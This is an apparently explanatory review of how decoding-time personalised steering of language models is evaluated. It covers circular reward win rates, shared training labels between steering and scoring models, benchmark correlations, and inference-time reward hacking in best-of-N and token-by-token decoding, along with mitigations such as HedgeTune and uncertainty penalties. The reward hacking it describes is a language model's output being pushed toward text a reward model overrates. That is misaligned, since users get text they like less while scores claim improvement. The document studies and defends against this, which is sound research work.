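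On held-out preference pairs, the same reward model would be right about half the time, because its scores didn't affect which responses are in the pairs or which ones the user chose. Testing a reward model by ranking existing pairs therefore isn't circular, even when that model will later steer decoding. This also applies to policy accuracy.

In token-by-token steering the advantage isn't as easy to calculate, but the mechanism is similar. The procedure searches for text that the reward model scores highly, and the evaluation then uses the same reward model to score the result. Rezk and colleagues trace this practice to earlier work on reward-guided decoding, including ARGS. When they followed it, the reward model from GenARM gave the higher score to its own steered output on at least 99.8% of prompts with each of four base models. This result is compatible with both real personalisation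 and reward hacking, where the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

A low win rate is more informative than a high one. VPL, one of the personalised reward models in the same test, scored its own steered output higher on only 48% to 51% of prompts, so steering had failed to reliably raise even the reward it was using. The circular win rate is therefore a reasonable check that steering raises the reward, but it doesn't measure user satisfaction. Rezk and colleagues also found that neither the win rate nor either type of accuracy predicted how closely the generated text matched what users had written.

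### Using a separate reward model

One remedy is to steer with one reward model and score with another. Researchers sometimes call the scoring model a "gold" or "oracle" reward model. In the example with arbitrary numbers, an unrelated evaluator would prefer the selected response only half the time, so the false improvement would disappear.

Kim and colleagues used this design to test Drift, which steers with a weighted list of attributes such as "concise". In their Perspective dataset, GPT-4 scored answers while following descriptions of ten invented people, with about 7,600 examples per person on average. Drift learned its attribute weights from 100 of these. They trained the gold reward model, a separate 8-billion-parameter model, on the full training set, and it ranked more than 85% of test pairs correctly. The gold model scored Drift's output higher than the unsteered model's 61% of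 the time with one base model and 62% with another.

Random mistakes by the gold model would make Drift look worse than it is. If the gold model misranked 15% of comparisons regardless of which response was better, an observed win rate of 61% would correspond to a true rate of about 66%. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. If the gold model overrated a feature that Drift amplified, the observed win rate would be too high, and the gold model's accuracy on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

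Two reward models trained on similar data are especially likely to make the same systematic mistakes. If both score longer answers higher, for example, steering with one would raise the score from the other, even for a user who wants short answers.

Suppose the steering model and the evaluator each misrank 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the evaluator will correctly rank 80% of the pairs that the steering model misranks, but if they misrank exactly the same pairs, it will rank none of those correctly.

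*Rewards-in-Context* (2024), a paper on balancing several rewards, reports a correlation of 0.60 between the scores that two versions of an open reward model gave to a standard set of conversations. The two versions were trained on very similar data, so similar training data needn't produce near-identical evaluators. The correlation doesn't measure shared mistakes, because two models also agree when both are right. Measuring those mistakes would require human judgements of the same responses, preferably steered ones, because steering may produce text unlike anything in the training data.

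Evaluators can also share labels with the steering model in less obvious ways. PAD's reward model learned from about 225,000 examples, of which 160,000 came from a dataset that Chen and colleagues scored by following the guidelines in *Rewards-in-Context*. *Rewards-in-Context* scores this dataset with three open reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Chen and colleagues use the same three models to calculate PAD's mean reward. The evaluators therefore probably labelled most of the data that PAD's reward model learned from, though this is an inference from the two papers' descriptions. If so, PAD's rise in mean reward shows that it learned to imitate these three models and can steer towards text that they score highly, but it is much weaker evidence that people would like the text.

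An evaluator can also influence the steering if it is used to tune the method's settings, even if it never scores a token during generation. Chen and colleagues chose PAD's steering weight and number of candidate tokens to maximise average reward on validation data. A good separate evaluator would have different training labels and no role in choosing the settings.

### How method papers test themselves

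The table compares the main tests of text generated by PAD, Drift and CoSteer. The last column shows whether each paper also reports results from simply putting the user's information in the prompt. If prompting works as well, beating the unsteered model isn't a reason to use a more complicated method.

| Method | Steering signal | Main measures | What steering and scoring share | Prompting baseline? |
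|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | A reward model that reads a description of the preference | Mean reward from separate reward models; win rate according to GPT-4 | Probably the labels behind most of the training data | Yes |
| Drift | A small model's attribute scores, weighted using 100 preference pairs | Win rates according to a gold reward model and a GPT judge | GPT-4's judgements in the role of each persona | No |
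| CoSteer, stated preferences | A small model's predictions with and without the user's information | Mean reward from a separate reward model | No reward model or preference labels in the steering | Yes |
| CoSteer, personalised writing | The same difference between predictions | GPT-4o ratings; overlap with reference texts | No reward model or preference labels in the steering | Yes |

None of the three papers relies only on the reward that steered the text. For PAD, GPT-4 also compared the outputs, and by its judgement prompting achieved most of what PAD did, even though prompting did not raise the mean reward. On the test set described above, the mean reward was 0.30 for the prompted model, 0.32 for the unsteered model and 1.28 for PAD. But GPT-4 preferred the prompted model's text to the unsteered model's 78% of the time, close to PAD's 84%. When the methods aimed at all three qualities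 together, the win rates were 76% for prompting and 78% for PAD.

The two measures differ even more for Personalized Soups, a method that merges models trained for different preferences. It had the lowest mean reward of any method on this test set but the second-highest GPT-4 win rate, 81%. Reward models for the same quality can also give conflicting scores. One of PAD's two harmlessness scores rose from 0.83 to 1.03, while the other fell from 0.97 to 0.93. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward scores sometimes conflict with GPT-4's judgements and may be unreliable. GPT-4's judgements aren't necessarily right either, since LLM judges have their own biases.

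Chen and colleagues also tested preferences that PAD was not trained on, such as a wish for expert or creative answers. They used only GPT-4 to judge the responses, and PAD had a higher win rate than prompting for all eight combinations. This is better evidence for PAD than the mean rewards are, because it doesn't depend on scores from the three open reward models.

Drift's two evaluators agree closely. The GPT judge preferred Drift's output 63% of the time with both base models, and the gold reward model preferred it 61% and 62% of the time. This agreement is less reassuring because the evaluators aren't independent. The gold model learned from judgements GPT-4 made in the role of each persona, and the judge follows the same procedure. Kim and colleagues chose this design so that the evaluation would apply exactly the criteria that produced the training data. That is reasonable in an experiment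 with invented users, where GPT-4's judgement in effect defines what each user wants, but it means that both win rates measure how well Drift satisfies GPT-4's idea of a person.

Kim and colleagues tested Drift on real users' preferences by measuring how well it ranked existing PRISM pairs. They also gave examples of generated text, but did not calculate a win rate. They explain that scoring new text properly would require going back to the same people, which is rarely possible with an existing dataset.

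The Drift paper's comparison of generated text also has no prompting baseline. Drift is meant for people who can't describe their own taste, but the prompt could have included some of the 100 preference pairs instead of a description. Another baseline could have put the personas' descriptions in the prompt, which would have shown how much of the possible improvement Drift achieves.

Of the three, CoSteer separates steering from evaluation most cleanly, because its steering needs no reward model. For the preferences "concise", "creative", "uplifting" and "verbose", *CoSteer* scores the text with ArmoRM, an open reward model. A high score could still reflect ArmoRM's mistakes, but the steering didn't search for text that ArmoRM would score highly. For personalised writing, *CoSteer* compares the output with what users wrote and also uses human evaluation.

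CoSteer's main results cover five pairs of models and 15 measures, or 75 comparisons. The large model with the user's information in its prompt beat CoSteer in 59 of them. The paper treats this prompted model as a near-upper bound instead of a competitor, because it requires sending private information to the cloud, which CoSteer is designed to avoid. That is fair for users who need the privacy, but the results favour prompting for anyone willing to share the information.

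Yu and colleagues report that EXACT, which selects attributes and adds them to the prompt, models preferences more accurately and generates better text than other decoding-time methods. Correct rankings on the pairs used to select the attributes mostly show that the search worked, so only held-out pairs can show that the attributes apply more widely. Because EXACT is a form of prompting, the most useful baseline is a prompt containing the user's past choices without any selected attributes.

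Evaluating a method that learns from a simulated user can be circular even without a shared reward model. In T-POP's experiments, the method learned from GPT-4o's choices. If GPT-4o then judged the final text by the same assigned preference, it would be grading text steered by its own choices. UserAlign would have the same problem if one language model both made the comparisons and judged the winner. When a real person makes the comparisons, they are direct evidence of what that person likes, but only among the responses in the pool.

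## Do these metrics predict the text a steered model produces?

In December 2025, Rezk and colleagues concluded that no existing metric predicts whether a steering method's text will match what users want. They had measured reward-model accuracy, policy accuracy, reward win rate and the generated text for the same methods. If they are right, a developer who picks the method with the best reward-based score can't assume it will produce the best text.

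Their results show that a method can do well on all three metrics and still produce much worse text than the unsteered model. They are weaker evidence that the metrics are useless in general, because the study compares few methods and some of the rewards probably had little influence on the text.

### Three datasets and one way of steering

Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on one group of users, adapted them to new users with a small number of preference pairs, and tested them on further pairs from the new users.

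| Dataset | Responses in each pair | Training users | New users | Pairs per new user | Base model sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts, with a simple two-way split in users' taste in style | 10 | 31 | 100 | 135M, 360M, 1.7B |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,232 | 139 | 14.5 on average | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 485 | 126 | 49.2 on average | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B |

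The reward models had 135 million parameters for TLDR and 0.5 billion for the other two datasets, regardless of the base model's size.

The personalised reward models represent users in different ways. LoRE learns several shared reward functions and gives each user their own weighted mix of them. LoRE-Alt uses the same design but trains it by alternating between the shared functions and the users' weights. PReF infers a new user's taste from patterns in other people's choices. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, and VPL turns a user's preference pairs into a short list of numbers. MPU and its variant MPU-Avg are simple baselines with a small network for each user.

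Three other reward models are not personalised. Global RM computes its reward from the last token of a response, Global RM-v2 averages rewards over all the tokens, and GenARM scores each next token directly. All the reward models except PAL can steer text generation through the ARGS procedure, so PAL has only a reward-model accuracy.

Pref-LaMP is the study's new dataset, built from LaMP's paper titles. The preferred response is the title the researcher wrote for an abstract, and the rejected one is the title of a similar abstract by someone else. For an abstract about detecting spam reviews, for example, the rejected title might come from another group's paper on fake product ratings. The researcher's title also serves as the reference text, so the same dataset can test ranking and writing.

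### Does reward-model accuracy carry over to the steered score?

On TLDR, LoRE's reward model ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly, and the full score used for steering ranked about 81% correctly with all three base models. The base models alone ranked only 62% to 65% correctly. MPU's reward model ranked 76.8% of pairs correctly, but its full score ranked only 50% to 55% correctly, worse than the base model alone.

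Rezk and colleagues summarised the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. Tau is the share of item pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy on TLDR was 0.31 with the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. A tau of 0.08 means that the two metrics put only 54% of pairs of methods in the same order.

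These values are imprecise because only eight methods have both scores on TLDR. With so few methods, tau would have to reach about 0.57 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging each method's training runs before ranking the methods changes tau to 0.21 for the smallest base model and −0.14 for the other two, so the published values probably treat every run as a separate data point. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a moderately useful one.

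The weak correlation may also come partly from how Rezk and colleagues chose λ, the weight on the reward. For TLDR and PRISM, they set λ separately for each trained reward model, to maximise policy accuracy on held-out pairs from the training users. If a reward model is useless, this procedure should select a small λ, so that the base model determines the ranking. GenARM and Global RM-v2 fit that pattern. Their reward-model accuracies on TLDR were 54% and 39%, yet their policy accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other with every base model. Tuning λ limits the harm from bad reward models, which weakens the correlation even though an accurate reward model is still just as valuable.

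On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues highlight what they call a complete inversion there, where VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward-model accuracy was 9.6 points below the global model's. Their appendix only partly supports this claim.

| Policy accuracy on PRISM | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 66.4% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 63.8% |
| Global RM | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

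VPL leads with the two smaller base models and the global model leads with the two larger ones, but the gaps are all small. The test used one pair from each of 139 users, so each pair accounts for 0.7 percentage points. The largest gap is less than three pairs and the smallest is less than one. So on PRISM, a clear lead in reward-model accuracy nearly disappeared in the steered score but didn't reverse.

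### Good scores and worse titles

The Pref-LaMP results also cover the generated titles. The table gives these results for the 3B base model, with ROUGE-1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Reward win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 44.9 |
| Global RM | 85.0% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Global RM-v2 | 84.7% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 36.4 |
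| GenARM | 83.9% | 71.3% | 100.0% | 43.3 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 45.1 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 65.8% | 96.3% | 39.7 |
| MPU | 65.3% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 44.8 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45.2 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 68.8% | 56.1% | 45.0 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 36.0 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 75.7% | – | 45.6 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 46.8 |

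Global RM-v2 is the clearest example of these metrics failing to predict the text. It has the highest policy accuracy and nearly the highest reward-model accuracy, and by its own scores it improved 89.4% of the titles. But it is one of the worst methods in practice, and its titles share far fewer words with the researchers' own than the unsteered model's do. The loss is between 6 and 12 ROUGE-1 points with every base model, which is much too large to be noise.

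The win rates are circular, so a high one is weak evidence about the text a steered model produces. GenARM's win rate is 100%, although its ROUGE-1 is 1.6 points lower than without steering. Even ranking methods by win rate would be misleading, because LoRE (73.8%) and Global RM (99.9%) have the same ROUGE-1 of 45.14.

Training was unstable for LoRE-Alt and VPL, which their average scores don't show. The standard deviation of ROUGE-1 across runs is 9.4 for LoRE-Alt and 14.9 for VPL. If there were three runs, two LoRE-Alt scores near 45 and one near 29 would give the published average and standard deviation. Most runs may therefore have produced models that wrote ordinary titles, while one failed badly. This instability isn't visible in the average reward-model accuracy, because LoRE-Alt's accuracy barely varied between runs.

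Rezk and colleagues calculated tau between ROUGE-1 and each of the three metrics across all the steered methods, at each of the four sizes. All twelve values were slightly negative, from −0.19 to −0.02. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the negative sign reflects reward hacking, but values this small are common by chance with nine methods. The twelve values also aren't independent, because the same reward models appear at every size. Tau doesn't account for the size of the differences between methods either. LoRE, Global RM and MPU-Avg are within 0.02 points of one another, so no metric could be expected to predict their order.

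### Did the rewards change the text at all?

Those three methods score suspiciously alike. Their reward models differ in accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, yet their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.05 points of one another at every size, and their ROUGE-L and BERTScore results nearly match too. This could happen if the reward changes very few tokens, so that all three methods write almost the same titles.

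This is plausible because Rezk and colleagues set λ for Pref-LaMP to the value with the highest harmonic mean of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and inverse perplexity, a measure of how probable the text is per token. A harmonic mean falls sharply when any component is low. For example, if a small λ gave 0.45 for ROUGE-1, 0.68 for policy accuracy and 0.50 for inverse perplexity, and a larger one gave 0.36, 0.80 and 0.25, the harmonic means would be 0.53 and 0.37. The procedure would then select the smaller λ even though it ranks fewer pairs correctly. The appendix describes the procedure but doesn't list the chosen values.

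The policy accuracies also suggest that the rewards are weak. PReF's reward model ranks Pref-LaMP pairs with about chance accuracy, but its full score ranks 69% correctly, so most of that accuracy must come from the base model. The standard deviation across runs is 7.9 points for LoRE's reward-model accuracy but only 0.3 for its policy accuracy. If the reward mattered much to the score, runs with more accurate reward models should have had noticeably higher policy accuracy.

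The three methods beat the unsteered model by 0.3 points at 3B and 1.6 at 1.5B. Reward models of very different quality gave the same improvement, so it probably comes from something they share, such as the decoding procedure. However, Global RM's win rate of 99.9% means its titles must differ from the unsteered ones on nearly every prompt. The win rate could reflect a small formatting difference that this reward model scores higher, or real changes that ROUGE does not detect. Reporting how often two methods produce exactly the same title would settle the question.

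Global RM-v2's loss of more than eight points suggests the opposite problem, that the chosen weight was too large for this reward, since at λ = 0 reward-guided decoding just picks the base model's most likely token. A smaller λ might have avoided most of that loss, but it would also have lowered the policy accuracy that made the method look good. Each method has only one published result per base model, at one tuned weight. Plotting ROUGE-1 and policy accuracy against λ would show whether any weight improves the titles, which matters more to a developer than the correlation between methods.

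### Examples in the prompt

Rezk and colleagues also tried in-context learning with eight of the user's past preference pairs. Retrieving examples similar to the new abstract worked better than choosing them at random.

| ROUGE-1 on Pref-LaMP | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Best reward-guided method | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| Random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
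| Retrieved examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the 7B model, retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, and the advantage grew with more than eight examples. With the 0.5B model, retrieved examples scored slightly lower than an unsteered prompt on ROUGE-1, but raised ROUGE-L from 34.8 to 35.6 and BERTScore from 67.7 to 68.2. Small models seem to benefit less from examples, so the recommendation to use in-context learning applies to models of about 3B parameters and above.

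This is the study's most useful practical finding, because it doesn't depend on the correlations or on circular scores. The reward-guided methods even had an advantage, since ROUGE-1 was part of the criterion for choosing λ. But the comparison becomes less equal as the base model grows, because in-context learning uses all 7 billion parameters to interpret the examples, while the reward still comes from a 0.5B model. A larger reward model might have narrowed the gap, but it would have needed more compute per token.

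The examples may also help for reasons other than the researcher's taste. They show the model what an academic title looks like, and retrieved ones probably contain technical terms that the new title needs. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement in overlap is due to the researcher's individual preferences.

### How much can paper titles show?

A paper's abstract largely determines the words in its title, so few of them reflect the author's style, and co-authors or editors may have chosen some of those. What people write may also not reflect what they want to read. Pref-LaMP is therefore a demanding test of whether steering can reproduce someone's wording, but a weak proxy for their preferences about advice, explanations or conversation.

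In Pref-LaMP's preference pairs, the rejected title belongs to a different paper, even when the topic is close. A reward model can therefore often reject it by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher. This probably explains why Global RM, which has no information about the user, gets 85% of pairs right. During generation, however, nearly every plausible title fits the abstract, so the reward must distinguish between different wordings of the same content. Reward-model accuracy on Pref-LaMP may fail to predict ROUGE-1 because the pairs test a different skill.

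The study also covers only one steering procedure, ARGS, which is prone to misjudging unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues suspect a deeper cause because GenARM, which avoids this problem by design, still did poorly. However, GenARM is only one counterexample, and it was not personalised. They left out best-of-N because generating many candidates is slow, but a reward model that ranks complete responses well is most likely to succeed with that method.

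Some of the methods tested differ from their published versions. PReF originally scored pairs, so Rezk and colleagues rewrote it to score single responses and changed how it is initialised. Its published PRISM results relied on GPT-4o-mini simulating exactly 50 users for every pair of replies. Real PRISM users rarely rated the same replies, so PReF lacks the overlap it needs. For LoRE-Alt, they left out a pretrained reward model that the original started from. They also report that LoRE's public code doesn't reproduce its published PRISM results. Real data represents users more fairly than simulated agreement does, but a poor score here doesn't show that a method would fail with the data and starting point its designers intended.

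Weak links between accuracy and results also appear outside personalisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a general reward-model benchmark, reports accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5% for eight strong reward models. Language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the highest score came from training with the least accurate reward model. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between their accuracy and the performance of the models they trained. On one of its benchmarks, nearly all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, which makes any correlation hard to detect. A score that also checked the reward models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with performance.

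### A benchmark that reports a stronger link

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy, provided the benchmark contains the right pairs. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions that people posted online about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with about five rubric aspects, the points the asker wanted an answer to cover.

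Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses for every question. Its prompt listed the same aspects each time, as things the user expected for the preferred response and as things to avoid for the rejected one. In one example, a doctoral student bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred response recommends talking honestly with the supervisor and proposes a change of direction. The rejected response suggests moving towards a more interesting discipline but never mentions the supervisor.

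Human annotators rated the preferred answers at 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering the personal aspects, and the rejected ones at 1.4 to 1.5. Ma, Gao and colleagues say that the answers differ only in this respect, but the preferred answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for helpfulness. In the example, an answer that ignores the supervisor is less helpful as well as less personal, because it doesn't answer the student's question. General reward models with no information about the user ranked up to 76% of pairs correctly, which the paper attributes to overlap between personal wishes and ordinary good advice.

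Ma, Gao and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts results by using six general reward models in two ways. They first used each one to choose the best of 16 answers from a 0.5B language model. They then used each one to train that language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO changes the model's weights, so it isn't decoding-time personalisation. A 32B language model judged the answers by how well they covered the aspects. The accuracies below are averages over the three topics.

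| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The benchmark's top-ranked reward model performed best in both uses, but the model it ranked last, at 54.4%, came second in both. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, it was 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

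Ma, Gao and colleagues emphasise a more impressive number, a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.92 for best-of-16. NDCG gives much more weight to the top of a ranking, which suits a developer who only wants the best model. With six models and the paper's weights, however, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The 0.92 therefore mostly reflects putting the right model first. They defend the rankings by showing that each model's accuracy is precise to about three percentage points, but that precision comes from using many questions and doesn't show that the pattern would hold for other reward models.

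The judge also scores the generated text on the same aspects that separate preferred from rejected answers in the benchmark. This gives *Personalized RewardBench* an advantage over the two earlier benchmarks, whose pairs reflect other criteria. The evaluation still isn't circular, because the reward models never see the aspects and don't judge their own output. Ma, Gao and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, which were written to differ sharply. They don't report the same check for the 0.5B model's answers, which probably differ much less.

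### Can both studies be right?

Both studies found weak correlations but drew opposite conclusions. Rezk and colleagues took theirs, over eight or nine methods, as evidence that accuracy doesn't predict results, while Ma, Gao and colleagues took theirs, over six models, as evidence that it does. Neither study compared enough methods or models to establish its claim.

They also use the reward differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-N, although it can be worse than a less accurate one for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N needs only the right order among complete responses, whereas token-by-token steering also depends on the size of the reward and on how the reward model scores unfinished text. Accuracy should therefore matter more in the best-of-16 test than in Rezk and colleagues' experiments.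 But the proof covers only perfect reward models, so it can't be used to predict how well one with 70% or 85% accuracy will do.

An ordinary reward model still does poorly on paper titles when the decoding method is changed to best-of-N. Zhang and He generated 30 titles for each abstract in the LaMP task from which Pref-LaMP derives. Choosing with a global reward model worked no better than choosing at random. For 46% of abstracts, titles with higher rewards tended to overlap less with the researcher's own title. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found a similar result with 64 candidates and much larger reward models. On paper titles, the best of four general reward models achieved only 2% of the ROUGE-L improvement that would come from always choosing the candidate closest to the reference text.

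A different measurement does predict the result. Zhang and He calculated the correlation ρ between a reward model's scores and quality, using candidates that the language model itself had generated. They derived an approximation for the average quality of the chosen response:

quality with N candidates ≈ average quality + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

Here σ is the spread in quality between candidates and c is a constant, at most about 1.4. If σ is 5 ROUGE points, c is 1.4 and N is 30, a ρ of 0.2 improves the result by about 2.6 points and a ρ of 0.6 by about 7.7. Extra candidates don't help if ρ is zero, and they make the result worse if it is negative. After an adjustment for users and prompts on which the reward model fails, the predictions differed from the measured scores by 1.7% to 4.4% on average, depending on the reward model.

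This success is partly built in, because Zhang and He calculated both the correlation and the final quality from ROUGE. The formula can't show that users would like the chosen text, but it does show that a useful accuracy test should pair alternative responses to the same prompt from the model being steered. Each Pref-LaMP pair contains the titles of two different papers. The pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* come from a much stronger model than the one that wrote the candidates. The judge gave even the rejected answers in those pairs an average of 0.39, while no best-of-16 score exceeded 0.23, apparently on the same scale.

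Training on suitable pairs also helps. Ma, Zhang and Zhao trained a small scoring network on the language model's own candidates, labelled by ROUGE-L, and it chose better than all four general reward models on each of their nine datasets. It also did better under BLEU, another overlap measure it hadn't been trained on. But the way a reward is used matters even when the reward is good. When they used the same network to steer token by token, it achieved only a small part of the improvement on most datasets, and on news headlines it did worse than an unsteered sample.

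The choice of outcome measure can matter as much as the choice of reward model. Ma, Zhang and Zhao also tested InternLM2 7B and Skywork 8B on a subset of the questions in *Personalized RewardBench*. Using either model to choose among 64 candidates gave no more overlap with the reference answers than taking a single sample, though both had clearly improved coverage of the personal aspects in the earlier test. Gemini wrote these reference answers, which were released with *Personalized RewardBench*, to cover those same aspects, although the paper describes all its references as written by users. The language models and prompts differed between the tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but a reward model may well help an answer cover what someone asked for without bringing its wording closer to a reference.

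A metric that predicts overlap may still not measure personalisation. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave trained reward models another user's preference data or fitted settings on product and business recommendations, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every candidate text came from a prompt containing the right user's profile, so the reward models were mostly selecting text that was better for any user.

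## Why can the reward rise when the preference is not followed?

A reward model estimates how much a user would like a response, and steering pushes the output towards text with a high estimate. The reward can therefore rise either because the text suits the user better or because the reward model overrates it. Overrating has several causes, which need different remedies.

### Selection favours overrated responses

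Suppose a language model writes five plans for studying Spanish for the user who can't stand gamified learning. The table shows the score out of ten the user would give each plan and the reward model's estimate of that score.

| Plan | User's score | Reward model's error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Weekly film | 6 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| Grammar workbook | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
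| Badges | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Leaderboard | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The reward model's errors average zero, and it ranks six of the ten pairs correctly. But best-of-N with all five plans returns the one with badges, which the user likes less than the average plan. The next table shows the average results when best-of-N draws only some of the five plans at random.

| Candidates | Average reward of the chosen plan | Average user's score |
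|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much. The paper uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point after which true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Here the threshold is two candidates.

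Ordinary testing can miss the errors that cause this because they can be rare. If 0.1% of responses are so overrated that they beat all the others, best-of-N returns one of them 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can deteriorate once N passes a threshold, even if the reward model's average error on the base model's responses is small.

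They also proved a limit that applies to every selection method. In the worst case, the chosen response falls short of a good one by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C is larger when the base model rarely writes good responses. With ε = 0.1, this worst-case shortfall is at least 0.1 if about one response in 16 is good, and at least 0.25 if about one in 100 is. Users who want something the base model rarely writes are therefore the most exposed to reward errors.

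Personalised reward models may also make larger errors. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that they are more prone to reward hacking because they learn from a small and possibly narrow sample of one user's feedback. The claim is plausible, but the paper offers it as a caution rather than a measured result.

### Stopping earlier, or penalising unusual responses

If quality rises and then falls as N grows, a developer can look for the N at which it peaks. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that estimates this N from a sample of responses with both rewards and true scores. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(s · reward). At s = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large s gives ordinary best-of-N. With all five study plans as candidates, the user's score averages 5.2 at s = 0.25, compared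 with 4.0 for always taking the plan with the highest reward.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. The theorem is too broad because it is stated for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the only good responses are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of reward and those in the top 1%. Best-of-N then returns a good response 21% of the time with one candidate, 26% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so average quality reverses twice. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-N if a response's quality reverses at most once as its reward increases. That may be common, but a developer should check a range of N instead of stopping at the first decline.

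Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 80,000 preference pairs labelled by a larger "gold" reward model. Selecting with the small models often raised the gold reward at first and then lowered it, and tuning the strength of selection avoided most of the loss. When a small model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, not selecting at all worked best. These experiments used general preferences, with the gold model standing in for people. Personalisation makes the tuning harder because the true scores have to come from the user, and a developer who had plenty of those could use them to train a better reward model.

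Another approach lowers the reward of responses on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the base model. The network reproduces them less accurately on unusual responses, so its error serves as a warning:

cautious reward = reward − λ · (prediction error)²

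They tested this on reasoning problems with known answers, using up to 512 candidates. The small network was trained only on responses to problems from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions.

| Accuracy | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
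| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, a long, wrong answer had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates but fell to 996th after the penalty. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a bad reward model without making its scores more informative.

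Typical responses are also a questionable target for personalisation. Correct answers to a mathematics problem often look alike, but a user with unusual taste may want exactly the response that the penalty pushes down. Training the network on responses that the user liked might help, if there were enough of them. Huang and colleagues instead limit how far selection can move from the base model's distribution. They proved that their method's quality doesn't deteriorate as N grows, but the limit also restricts unusual responses.

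### Scores for unfinished text

Another problem is that reward-guided decoding has to score fragments of responses. In ARGS, the reward model is trained only by comparing complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give fragments any score. Two reward models can give the same score to every complete response, and so have the same training loss, but give completely different scores to the beginnings of those responses.

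In one extreme example, every fragment scores zero until the last token. Reward-guided decoding then makes the same choices as the base model except at the last token, so a user who dislikes badges still gets them whenever the base model would have written them. Other fragment scores could steer the text in ways unrelated to the final reward. Both failures are relatively easy to detect because the finished text won't reliably have a higher reward than unsteered text.

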